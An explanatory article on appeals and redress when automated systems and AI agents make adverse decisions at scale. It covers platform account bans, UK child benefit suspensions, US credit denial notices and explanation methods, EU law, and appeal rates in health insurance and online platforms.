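# Appeals and redress for decisions made by AI agents at scale

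## What an appeal is for, and why volume defeats it

An appeal is a request to review a decision and change it if it is wrong. Courts, benefit offices, banks and insurers have long heard appeals, and their procedures are mostly designed for a staff that can read every complaint. Software now refuses loans, stops payments and closes online accounts by the million. If even a few per cent of those decisions are wrong, people with good grounds to complain far outnumber the staff available to review their cases.

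In June 2025, Meta permanently disabled the Instagram account that Madison Archer, a beautician, had built up for her business over nine years. She had posted a video of herself with her daughter, which Meta mistook for a breach of its rules on child sexual exploitation. She appealed within minutes, and Meta rejected the appeal. Meta restored the account only after the Australian broadcaster ABC News asked about it, and then told her it was sorry to have "got this wrong". Archer believes that no person ever looked at the video, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on ABC's report.

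David, a user in Aberdeen, had a similar experience that month. Arise TV's *Meta AI under fire over vile child exploitation accusations* reports that Meta disabled his accounts on 4 June, denied his appeal, and reinstated him within hours of journalists raising his case on 3 July. Both users had an appeal, but a journalist got the decision changed each time.

### Terms

Archer's ban was an *adverse decision*, one that denies, removes or worsens something for the person it concerns. Refusing a loan or stopping a benefit is also an adverse decision. *Redress* is everything a decision-maker does to put a wrong decision right, including reversal, repayment and compensation. Archer got a reversal and an apology. Payment for the weeks when customers could not find her would also count as redress.

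An appeal can go to the body that made the decision (*internal review*) or to an outside body (*external review*). British child benefit has both. A parent whose payments stop can ask HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that pays the benefit, for a "mandatory reconsideration". If HMRC stands by its decision, the parent can appeal to an independent tribunal, as the charity Working Families explains. A parent who wins at the first stage gets payments backdated to the day they stopped, according to Citizens Advice's *Challenging a Child Benefit decision*.

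An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and takes actions with effects outside the conversation. The *deployer* is the company or agency that puts the agent to work and in whose name it decides. Most of the experience with mass appeals comes from simpler systems, such as a classifier that flags a video or a program that compares two databases. But an agent told to reduce overpayments could compare the records, write to the parent, stop the money, read the reply and rule on it, all without a clerk.

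### Three purposes

People who appeal want the wrong decision changed, the cause of the mistake fixed, and somebody to tell them what happened and why. An appeals process can do one of these and fail at the others.

Ryan, whose story appeared in the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*, got his case corrected but little else. Meta had wrongly accused him of breaking its child abuse rules. At the end of July 2025, after two months, Instagram restored his account and told him he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta's press office about his case, Meta banned him again, this time from Facebook as well. Facebook restored his account after two days, but he was still locked out of Instagram when he spoke to the BBC. Nobody outside Meta knows what triggered the second ban, but the obvious guess is that whatever flagged him the first time was still running.

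Software makes this sort of failure more likely because it repeats its mistakes. Washenko (2026) reported in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May* that a bug in the chat platform's safety systems may have caused around 8,200 wrongful bans from May 2026 onwards. A process that corrects only individual cases would need around 8,200 separate appeals to undo the bug's effects. The alternative is *system-wide correction*, which means changing the rule or model behind an error and reopening every case it affected, whether or not the person appealed.

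HMRC did something close to this in the autumn of 2025. That August it had begun comparing child benefit claims with Home Office records of air travel to find parents who had moved abroad. It stopped payments to 23,794 claimants and asked them to prove that they lived in the United Kingdom. Many had come home by a route missing from the data, and others had never left. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* reports that Sharna Vincent lost her payments over a trip to Portugal that her family had cancelled because of serious illness.

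By April 2026 HMRC had cleared 14,156 of the suspended claimants (59%) and found 38% ineligible, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, the government's auditor. The 59% may be somewhat high, because HMRC had by then let people confirm their residence by telephone without documents. HMRC automatically restored payments to 5,327 of those cleared, without their having to win an appeal, after searching its payroll tax records for signs that they were still working in the UK.

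That was a real correction and much quicker than thousands of separate appeals, but payroll records do not cover the self-employed. HMRC had stopped payments to Jess Paine, a self-employed university lecturer, over a work trip to Mexico for which she never checked in. She sent in all her bank statements and medical records. When she asked why HMRC had a record of a flight she had not taken but none of the journeys she had made that year, staff told her they did not have that information. The National Audit Office found that by April 2026 HMRC had paid only £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, about £63 each.

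The third purpose of an appeal, giving the person an answer, matters even when the decision was right. In September 2026 Meta closed the accounts of Jasmine Ault, a marketing consultant in Toronto, one of which was 20 years old. According to SmarterArticles, she appealed and learned within minutes that her case was closed and that she could not appeal again, but nobody told her which rule she had broken on Facebook. Ault suspects that a hacker got in. If Meta did have a sound reason to close the accounts, she still has no way of knowing it.

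*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that people need more than accuracy to accept a decision-maker's authority. They also look for reasons they can follow and "a credible second look", and without these even an accurate decision seems arbitrary to them. Abiri bases this on research into procedural justice, which finds that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when the authority explains itself and hears them out. If acceptance is the only test, however, a courteous, well-written refusal might reconcile someone to a wrong decision. Abiri therefore asks for remedies that repair both the outcome and the rule. This requirement is needed because writing a good letter takes a deployer much less effort than conducting a good review.

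### Four settings

The law has required explanations for decisions about credit longer than for any other kind. For about half a century, a US lender that refuses an application has generally had to give the applicant its main reasons, but it does not have to reconsider the application.

Benefits agencies offer the most extensive hearings, because a stopped payment can cause someone to miss rent within weeks. Their disputes are often about timing, especially whether payments continue during an appeal. HMRC at first stopped payments on the day it opened an enquiry.

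People can hardly do without their platform accounts, but they have weak protection against losing them wrongly. A Google account can hold a person's email and photos and receive the password resets for their other accounts. Google wrongly suspended a developer's account in November 2026 and restored it within a day, but Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, pointed out that the developer had a viral post and a contact at Google DeepMind, while most people have only the appeal form. At Meta, an appeal against a wrongful ban often goes to more AI, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*.

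Content moderation boards are separate from a platform's ordinary staff and review what it removes. The best known is Meta's Oversight Board, which takes very few cases and uses them to press for changes that affect everyone. In its first decision on a disabled account, the Oversight Board (2026) upheld the ban and called for appeals in which users can give written reasons and people review the borderline cases first. The European Union has tried the opposite approach, using outside bodies to settle large numbers of individual disputes.

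### The correction rate

The *correction rate* is the share of all wrong adverse decisions that somebody in the end puts right. A wronged person gets redress through an appeal only by passing four points in turn, so the rate is a product:

correction rate = share of wronged people informed × share of those who appeal × share of those appeals reversed × share of reversals carried out

An example with invented figures shows how quickly the product shrinks. A deployer makes 1,000,000 adverse decisions, and 5% of them (50,000) are wrong. Of the 50,000 people wronged, 80% (40,000) learn of the decision and of their right to contest it, and 12.5% of those (5,000) appeal. Reviewers reverse 60% of the decisions appealed (3,000), and the deployer carries out 90% of the reversals (2,700). The deployer therefore corrects 5.4% of its wrong decisions, and the other 47,300 stand.

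Of the four shares, only the second might look alarming. But because the shares multiply, fixing just one of the others does little. If reviewers reversed every wrong decision that reached them, the correction rate would rise from 5.4% to 9%. Doubling the share of wronged people who appeal would raise it to 10.8%, even with no improvement in the reviewers.

The 5% is the *error rate*, the share of all adverse decisions that are wrong, and deployers seldom publish one. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, came close in January 2025, when he wrote that Meta had removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024 and that one to two in every ten of these actions may have been mistakes. Meta has since reported that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram. Both figures appear in SmarterArticles, but Kaplan's is a share of removals, while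 the later one is a share of everything people post. Meta takes no action on nearly all of those posts, so the later figure would be small even if a good part of the removals were wrong.

Complaint figures mislead in a similar way. HMRC pointed out to the National Audit Office that complaints about its child benefit checks had stayed low, in a year when it had suspended payments to more than 14,000 people it later cleared. Complaints would be expected to stay low if few wronged people get as far as complaining.

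### The workload

Some of the 950,000 people whose cases the deployer decided correctly also appeal, because they disagree with the rule, have misunderstood it, or have nothing to lose by trying. If 2% of the 950,000 appeal, they add 19,000 appeals to the 5,000 from people who were wronged. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 24,000 takes 4,000 hours, which is a month's work for 25 people at 160 hours each.

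The *reversal rate*, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers change, is 12.5% (3,000 of 24,000), assuming that they never overturn a correct decision. A deployer could truthfully announce that reviewers had confirmed seven out of eight appealed decisions, even though roughly 95% of the wrong decisions would still stand.

Now the deployer keeps its 25 reviewers but hands the decisions to an AI agent, which makes ten times as many adverse decisions a month. If people appeal at the same rate, 240,000 appeals come in, which need 40,000 hours of review, and the reviewers have only 4,000. They can cut each review to one minute, which is barely enough time to open the file. They can let the queue grow by nine months of work every month. Or they can review one appeal in ten properly and refuse the rest unread. They would then correct the same 2,700 cases as before, but out of 500,000 wrong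 decisions instead of 50,000, so the correction rate would fall to 0.54%.

An obvious reply is that the agent may be better at the job. Suppose it makes a tenth as many mistakes per decision:

| | 1 million decisions, 5% wrong | 10 million decisions, 5% wrong | 10 million decisions, 0.5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 50,000 | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Appeals by wronged people | 5,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
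| Appeals by correctly decided people | 19,000 | 190,000 | 199,000 |
| All appeals | 24,000 | 240,000 | 204,000 |
| Hours at ten minutes each | 4,000 | 40,000 | 34,000 |

The better agent wrongs no more people than the old system did, which is a large gain. But this hardly helps the reviewers, since most of their work comes from people whose cases were correctly decided, and there are now ten times as many of those. The wronged are also harder to find, because they now file one in 41 appeals, down from about one in five. People may also appeal more often once AI makes complaints easy to write. Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case* reports that the workload of Australia's Fair Work Commission, which hears unfair dismissal claims, grew by more than 70% in three years, during which applicants began drafting claims with chatbots.

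HMRC ran into the staffing problem before it had made any decisions in the full programme. In its 2024 pilot, experienced staff had searched the payroll records before stopping anyone's money, which removed 12% of the matches. Those staff were not available in time for the larger programme. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC used temporary workers instead, judged the search too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. New cases rose from 219 in the first week to 5,240 in the week of 20 October, and a week later HMRC was handling 3,205 calls from claimants. HMRC told the auditor that its staff, not software, took each decision to suspend. If so, having a person make each decision did not prevent thousands of eligible parents from losing their payments.

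A deployer in this position can hire more reviewers, make fewer mistakes, or decide more slowly. When HMRC started again in March 2026, it went back to running the payroll search first and gave parents at least a month to reply before it stopped any payments. It also capped new cases at 50 a week, then raised the cap to 100 in the second half of April.

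## Notice and reasons: what credit denials teach

US credit law mainly addresses the first share in the correction rate, the share of wronged people who are informed. A lender that refuses an applicant must give its main reasons and name the source of any outside data, and the applicant can then have the data checked and corrected. Even if the data turn out to be wrong, the lender has no duty to reconsider the application.

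### What a refused applicant receives

Suppose a bank's software rejects a woman's application for a car loan. Two federal statutes govern the letter she gets. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending, entitles her to the reasons for the rejection. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which regulates the credit bureaus that keep files on people's borrowing, entitles her to know which bureau supplied the bank's data.

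Regulation B, which turns ECOA into detailed rules, normally gives the bank 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The notice must contain the decision, the names and addresses of the bank and its regulator, and a statement about discrimination, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *ECOA and FCRA Adverse Action Notice Overview*. The bank must also either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. If it chooses the second option, she has to ask before she learns anything useful.

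Under Regulation B, the bank cannot give as its reason that she fell short of its internal standards or missed the qualifying score, since both merely restate the refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the regulation, explains in its official *Comment for 1002.9* that the bank must disclose the factors it actually scored, even one as puzzling as the age of her car. It should generally list no more than four, because a longer list is unlikely to help her. It does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so the letter can list "length of residence" without mentioning that hers was too short.

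If the bank used a credit report, the FCRA requires the letter to include the bureau's name and contact details, and a statement that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it. The applicant can get a free copy of the report by asking within 60 days, and can dispute anything in it that is inaccurate or incomplete. If a credit score played a part, the bank must also disclose the score and up to four factors that lowered it (five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries). Under the commentary, these factors do not replace the bank's own reasons, so one letter can give different reasons for the low score and for the refusal.

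Her rights also depend on how the bank got the data, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out for rental histories. If the bank bought the history from a credit bureau, she gets the free copy and the right to dispute it. If a landlord sent it directly, she can ask the bank for the information it relied on. If she supplied it herself, the FCRA's duty to name an outside source does not apply. An AI agent assessing a loan might write to the landlord, buy a credit report and read her bank statements within a few minutes. The deployer can honour her rights only if it records where each fact came from.

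Some people who are turned away get no letter, because the duty to send one starts with an application. Under the CFPB's commentary, whether an exchange counts as an application depends on what the lender does. A bank that tells someone what terms they could expect has answered an inquiry, but once it evaluates the person's information, decides to decline and tells them so, it has refused an application and must send a notice. A bank's chatbot that looked over someone's finances and told them they would not qualify would seem to trigger the duty, even if the bank thought of the chat as customer service.

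### Disputing the data

Suppose the woman orders her credit report and finds missed payments that belong to somebody with the same name. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, she can tell the bureau, which then has 30 days to investigate free of charge, or up to 45 if she sends more evidence during that time. Within five business days, the bureau must pass the dispute to the *furnisher*, the company that supplied the entry. If the entry proves wrong or nobody can verify it, the bureau must correct or delete it.

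Deleting an entry that nobody can verify is a kind of *default decision*, a ruling for the complainant because the other side did not supply the material needed for review. It puts the burden on the companies that hold the records and spares the bureau from working out the truth of every old debt.

Other parts of the procedure also save the bureau work. It can end an investigation if it reasonably finds the dispute frivolous, including when the consumer has sent too little information, though it must tell her why. If it deletes the disputed entry within three business days, it avoids several duties, including passing the dispute to the furnisher. Deleting an entry can therefore take less work than investigating it. This helps a consumer with a real error, but it makes the number of deleted entries a poor measure of how many entries were false.

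The opposite risk is a superficial investigation. The furnisher that made the mistake also holds much of the evidence, and it may only compare the disputed entry with the same faulty record that produced it. The CFPB published guidance on proper investigations in 2013, 2014 and 2022, but withdrew all three documents on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The statute still requires a "reasonable reinvestigation" in which the credit bureau considers all relevant information the consumer sends.

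A successful dispute can affect more than one file. The bureau must take steps to keep the entry from reappearing, and the nationwide bureaus must run an automated system that lets furnishers report an error to all of them. If the woman asks, the bureau must also notify anyone she names who received the report in the past six months. If she loses, she can add a statement to her file explaining her side, which the bureau may limit to 100 words if it helps her write it.

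So the bank may learn that the missed payments were never hers, but the dispute procedure does not require the bank to act on this. She has to apply again, and by then someone else may have bought the car. In terms of the correction rate, the bureau has corrected the data, but the wrong decision still stands.

### How a lender picks its reasons

The right to dispute data is most useful when the denial letter points to the part of the file that contains the error. When the decision comes from a scoring model, the lender has to calculate which factors to name, and the result depends on the method it uses.

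Take a scorecard with three factors and invented figures. An applicant needs 150 points to pass, and the woman has 130.

| | Length of credit history | Payment record | Card balances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum points | 100 | 100 | 60 | 260 |
| Average of all applicants | 45 | 90 | 55 | 190 |
| Average of those who only just passed | 30 | 72 | 50 | 152 |
| The woman | 40 | 60 | 30 | 130 |

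One simple method is to count how many points she fell short of the maximum on each factor. She lost 60 on length of credit history, 40 on payment record and 30 on card balances. A bank that gives two reasons would name length of credit history first and payment record second.

*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, divide a result among the factors that jointly produced it. Here the result is the 60-point gap between her score and the average applicant's. The calculation starts with the average applicant, switches the three factors to the woman's values one at a time, and records how much the score changes at each step. This is repeated for all six possible orders, and each factor's changes are averaged. On a scorecard like this one, every factor adds its points regardless of the others, so the order makes no difference and a factor's Shapley value is her points minus the average.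 That gives −5 for length of credit history, −30 for payment record and −25 for card balances. The bank would now name payment record and card balances and leave out length of credit history, which came first under the other method.

The methods give different results because they compare her with different people. Hardly anyone gets the maximum score for length of credit history, so measuring against that maximum attributes her denial to a shortfall she shares with most of the people the bank approves.

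The CFPB's commentary accepts two methods, along with any other that gives substantially similar results. One compares the applicant with the average of all applicants, which on a simple scorecard is the same calculation as the Shapley values above. The other compares her with applicants who passed at or slightly above the minimum score. For the woman this gives +10, −12 and −20, so card balances become the main reason. Both methods give the same two reasons here but rank them differently. Counting from the maximum gives a different pair, and a bank that used it would have trouble showing its results were substantially similar.

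Without the other person's missed payments, her payment record would have earned, say, 90 points, bringing her total to 160, enough to pass. If the letter lists payment record first, she will probably check her credit report, but if it lists length of credit history first, she might think she should wait a few years.

In more complex models, the effect of one factor often depends on another. Suppose the model takes off another 24 points when an applicant has both a weak payment record and high card balances, which lowers the woman's score to 106. Whichever of the two factors is switched second takes the whole penalty. Averaging over the orders splits it evenly, so the Shapley values become −42 for payment record and −37 for card balances. But correcting the payment record alone would remove the entire penalty and raise her score by 54 points. Shapley values are a reasonable way to divide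 responsibility for a low score among the factors, but they do not measure how much a correction would raise it.

Many lenders assess applications in more than one stage, and the commentary requires the reasons for a denial to come from the stage at which the application failed. If an application passes scoring and a loan officer then refuses it, for example, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. A deployer could apply the same rule to an AI agent by logging the outcome of each step. The reasons are harder to identify when an agent reads a stack of documents and concludes "unstable income", because there are no points to compare and the explanation it writes may not match what led to the decision. The deployer could test the explanation by running the application again with a steadier income. If the agent still refuses, the stated reason was probably wrong or incomplete.

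### The two circulars

The CFPB addressed complex models in two policy statements. One of them, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), states that lenders must give the same reasons for credit decisions whatever technology they use, even if they rely on complex algorithms that they do not understand well enough to explain.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) says that a lender may not choose the closest reason on Regulation B's sample form if that reason is inaccurate. The form has 23 ready-made reasons and one blank field, as JD Supra describes it. If a lender's model rejects an applicant because of their profession, giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law. A lender that cuts a credit limit because of where the customer shops would probably have to name the type of shop or goods, rather than just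 write "purchasing history". In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had made cuts of this kind, reducing customers' credit for using businesses such as pawn shops and night clubs.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it gave reasons for the whole batch: it now wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement, and nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It left open the possibility of reissuing some of them.

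The withdrawal changed the law very little. ECOA still requires specific reasons, and the rule against simply checking the closest listed factor comes from Regulation B, which the circular quoted. Lenders and applicants lost the worked examples and, more importantly, the regulator's commitment to enforce them. The CFPB said in the same notice that it would limit its own enforcement to what statutes require, and noted that other federal agencies and the states have overlapping powers.

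The CFPB published a rule amending Regulation B on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) lists three major changes, none of them to the duty to give reasons. The rule narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, restricts lending programmes for disadvantaged groups, and takes the position that ECOA does not cover *disparate impact*, meaning neutral practices that fall harder on a protected group.

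The last change makes the reasons less useful. Notices are meant partly to expose discrimination, and an applicant may learn from one that the bank relied on a factor that mostly hurts people of her ethnicity. Under the new rule, that effect alone would not give her a claim under ECOA. The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations challenged the rule in court on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

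The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has issued guidance on AI. The advocacy group Better Markets says the guidance ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

Colorado will require more from 1 January 2027, when banks there must disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and let them correct inaccuracies (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). Seeing all the data would partly solve the scorecard problem, because the woman could find the payments wrongly recorded as missed,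 whichever two factors the bank named.

### Contestation and recourse

The woman could respond to her letter by paying down her credit cards and applying again. That is *recourse*, changing something about herself to get a different decision in future. Or she could object that the missed payments are not hers, which is *contestation*, challenging the decision as wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) write in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that recourse assumes the decision is correct, while contestation starts from the possibility that it is not. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe recourse as aimed at a future decision and contestation at a past one. They call a decision contestable when the person has enough information to demand that the decision-maker revoke it.

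Someone who needs to contest a decision and gets only advice on recourse may spend a year making up for the lender's mistake.

Freiesleben and colleagues work out where a decision can go wrong. A lender approves an applicant when

p̂(x̃) > τ

where x̃ is the data the lender holds about her, p̂ is the model's estimate of the probability that she will repay, and τ is the lowest probability the lender will accept. The decision is *epistemically correct* if it matches the one the lender would reach with her true data x and the true probability p(x). It is *normatively correct* if it matches what she would in fact do, repay or default. These can come apart, because a safe borrower may lose her job and default. The authors leave aside whether the lender's standards are fair and ask only whether it has met them. This is a narrow test, but a lender has difficulty rejecting it.

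They then look at three popular ways to explain a model's output and prove that none of them is enough to overturn a decision. One, LIME, estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the score for people similar to the applicant. Suppose it shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. If she is right to find this odd, the model has an error somewhere among cases like hers. But almost every model has errors, and her own result may still be correct. *Counterfactual explanations*, which describe a change that would have led to a different result, have the same weakness. She may learn that the lender would have approved someone almost identical to her, but that small difference may be a good reason to deny her, as it would be if she were 17 and the other applicant 18.

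A US credit notice can give her even less information than LIME, which shows whether each factor counted for or against her. If the letter lists only "length of residence", she could not tell if the model were penalising people for staying in one place.

According to Freiesleben and colleagues, three kinds of evidence can justify a reversal. The most straightforward is evidence that the data was wrong and that the correct data would have produced a different decision. Another is *overruling evidence*, a relevant fact that the model never considered. Their example is a student accused of cheating who produces her drafts and notes. Jess Paine gave HMRC the same kind of evidence when she sent bank statements to show that she had not left the country.

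The remaining kind is *predictive multiplicity*, where equally good models disagree about the same person. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, such as the random seed, and could easily have ended up with a different model of similar accuracy. Suppose a bank trains 100 such models, and 70 would refuse the woman and 30 would approve her. Either 70 of the models are wrong, if she ought to be approved, or 30 are, if she ought to be refused, so a model drawn at random from the set has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

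This seems a weaker ground for reversal than the other two. The 30% describes the risk in picking a model, and in this case most of the models also produce a refusal. Multiplicity is more useful for deciding which cases a person should review, since a lender can calculate it before sending any letter, without waiting for a complaint.

Both papers also propose letting people query the model a limited number of times. The woman could enter a clean payment record, see her score rise to 160, and know the dispute was worth pursuing. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that such access could expose a company's proprietary information and that handling extra evidence from applicants would cost money. Applicants might also use the queries to find out which false answers would get them approved. Capping queries and requiring documents before changing any decision would help prevent this.

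### Do reasons make a decision contestable?

Supporters of a right to explanation often present it as the means by which people contest decisions. Spelled out, the argument needs three premises:

1. The stated reasons are what actually led to the refusal.
2. A person who knows what led to the refusal can show whether it was wrong.
3. A person who can show that it was wrong can get it changed.

The first premise is mostly true of simple scorecards, because the law forbids invented reasons, but the bank's choice of method still affects which true reasons it gives the applicant. When an AI agent writes its own explanations, the premise needs testing before anyone relies on it.

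The second holds when the reason points to a fact the applicant knows to be false. If the letter cites unpaid debts and she has none, she can prove the error from her own records. It fails when the data are right and the model is bad, because she cannot see how the bank treated other people or what another model would have predicted. It can even fail when the data are wrong. Huang and Grote argue that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to detect data errors. Suppose a bank has recorded an income of $30,000 for someone who earns $40,000, and tells him it would have approved him if his income were $5,000 higher. He concludes that he needs $45,000, although he already earns more than enough.

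US credit law does not supply the third premise. The woman can send the bank her corrected report, and a sensible bank may well reconsider, but it doesn't have to. The best defence of this arrangement is that she can take the corrected report to a competing lender, which has an incentive to win good customers. Competition helps less if the other lenders use the same model, and it doesn't help somebody whose benefits have been stopped, because there is no other tax authority to apply to.

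Giving reasons can still be worthwhile even if it doesn't make decisions contestable. A lender that has to state its reasons must be able to find out what they are, which discourages it from using a model that nobody can explain. That protects all applicants, including those who never read their denial letters. Giving reasons also costs little, since software can write the letters.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

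European law ties explanations more closely to the right to contest a decision. When a company makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives that person the right to contest it and to obtain human intervention. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted "decision" broadly enough to cover some credit scores. The company that calculates the score can therefore have to honor these rights itself, whereas a US denial notice states that the credit bureau did not make the decision.

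In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the same court considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to their personal data. Neither the formula nor a technical description of every step would be enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

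Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender can cite "length of residence" without explaining how it counted. The European court requires a good deal more, because the company must explain how it used the data. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend giving people several kinds of evidence, including a chance to query the model, and say the GDPR arguably entitles people to all of it. That reading goes well beyond what the court decided.

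The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much a change in their data would have altered the result. That is a counterfactual explanation, with the weaknesses both papers describe. On the three-factor scorecard, the bank could truthfully tell the woman that it would have approved her with lower card balances. She might then spend months paying them down while somebody else's missed payments stayed on her file.

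## Who appeals, and what happens when appealing becomes cheap

Most people who receive a refusal and the reasons for it never object. *Access* is the share of wronged people who appeal, and it can be close to zero even when everyone has a formal right to appeal. It is the product of the first two shares of the correction rate, and in the invented example it was 10% (80% × 12.5%).

### Denials and appeals in US health insurance

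In 2024, insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for Affordable Care Act (ACA) plans, denied about 85 million claims for in-network care. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or 0.3%, according to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a US health policy research group. KFF says insurers upheld 66% of appealed denials, but its own counts give 63%, so patients won roughly 34% to 37% of the time.

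The 0.3% figure probably understates access to appeals, because many of the 85 million denials didn't wrong anyone. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information. A hospital can also file a new claim and get paid, but the old one still counts as denied.

People appeal far more often in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover more than half of those in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. These denials come before treatment, when a doctor has to ask the insurer to approve, say, chemotherapy or a hospital stay. Insurers refused 4.1 million of these requests in whole or in part in 2024. People appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers reversed their decisions at least partly in 80.7% of the appeals, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization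 Determinations in 2024* (2026). In traditional Medicare, where the government is the insurer and few services need approval, people appealed 6.4% of refusals in 2022, the latest year with comparable figures, and won 28.7% of those appeals.

A patient waiting for chemotherapy has more at stake than one arguing over a bill for past care, and her doctor is already dealing with the insurer. That probably explains much of the difference in appeal rates between the ACA plans and Medicare Advantage. But the share of denials appealed also ranges from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health, two Medicare Advantage insurers whose members have the same right to appeal. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, so its doctors may settle some disagreements before anyone files an appeal.

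### How often EU users object

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove or hide their content or suspend their account. In two years, users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal review, and the platforms reversed nearly 50 million (30%), according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Commission did not say how many decisions the platforms made in that period.

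Platforms must file a record of each decision in the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*, but the half-yearly totals vary widely. The database had 3.7 billion records for one 180-day period, and the Commission counted 2.4 billion for another six months. Kamanda's *The Hidden Patterns in 10 Billion Content Moderation Decisions* found over 10 billion in a third. Users would have contested 1.7% of decisions if every half-year had matched the lowest of these counts, and 0.4% if every half-year had matched the highest.

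Maynard's *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* points out that Google Shopping files the large majority of these records, almost all for product listings it has taken down. Most of the records therefore have little to do with anybody's posts or account. A shop with thousands of listings is unlikely to contest each removal.

Social media gives a more useful denominator. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) draws on 630 million records that eight large platforms filed for the second half of 2025. The records are incomplete. YouTube filed about 170,000 records of action it took on its own initiative against user content that broke its rules, but reported 30 million such actions in its separate transparency report. X filed no such records but reported 21 million actions.

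The eight platforms together reported about 794 million such actions in the six months. If the other three half-years were similar and all 165 million appeals had been against these eight, users would have contested about 5% of decisions. Some of the appeals were against other platforms, so the true figure for social media is probably lower.

| | Adverse decisions | Share appealed | Reversal rate | Reversals as a share of all adverse decisions |
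|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACA marketplace plans, 2024 | 85 million | 0.3% | 34–37% | 0.1% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 72,029 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |
| EU platforms, two years | No official total | Roughly 0.4–5% | 30% | Roughly 0.1–1.6% |

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The Medicare Advantage reversal rate in the table covers only the people who appealed, who are not a representative sample of everyone denied. It therefore doesn't show that insurers get four in five denials wrong. In the invented example, 10% of the wronged people appealed but only 2% of the others did, so reviewers reversed 12.5% of the appealed decisions (3,000 of 24,000) even though only 5% of all decisions were wrong.

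The reversal rate can also be lower than the error rate. Suppose 20% of the million decisions are wrong because a model marks down everyone in certain districts. The people affected cannot tell that this has happened, and only 1% of the 200,000 appeal, which gives 2,000 appeals. Another 16,000 come from the 800,000 people whose cases were decided correctly (2%, as before). If reviewers again reverse 60% of the wrong decisions that reach them, there are 1,200 reversals in 18,000 appeals, or 6.7%. The error rate is four times that in the first example but the reversal rate is about half, so a deployer that judged its model by its reversal rate would think the model had improved.

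Reversals do at least set a minimum. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by three authors at Meta, treat each reversal as a mistake the platform has admitted. If R is the number of reversals and F the number of wrong removals, then

F ≥ (1 − ε)R

where ε is the share of reversals that were not real admissions, for example because the platform restored a post out of goodwill or the user sent new evidence. In their illustration, a platform that has promised an error rate of at most 3% makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 of them. That is 4.7%, so it has broken its promise unless more than 36.2% of the reversals were not real admissions.

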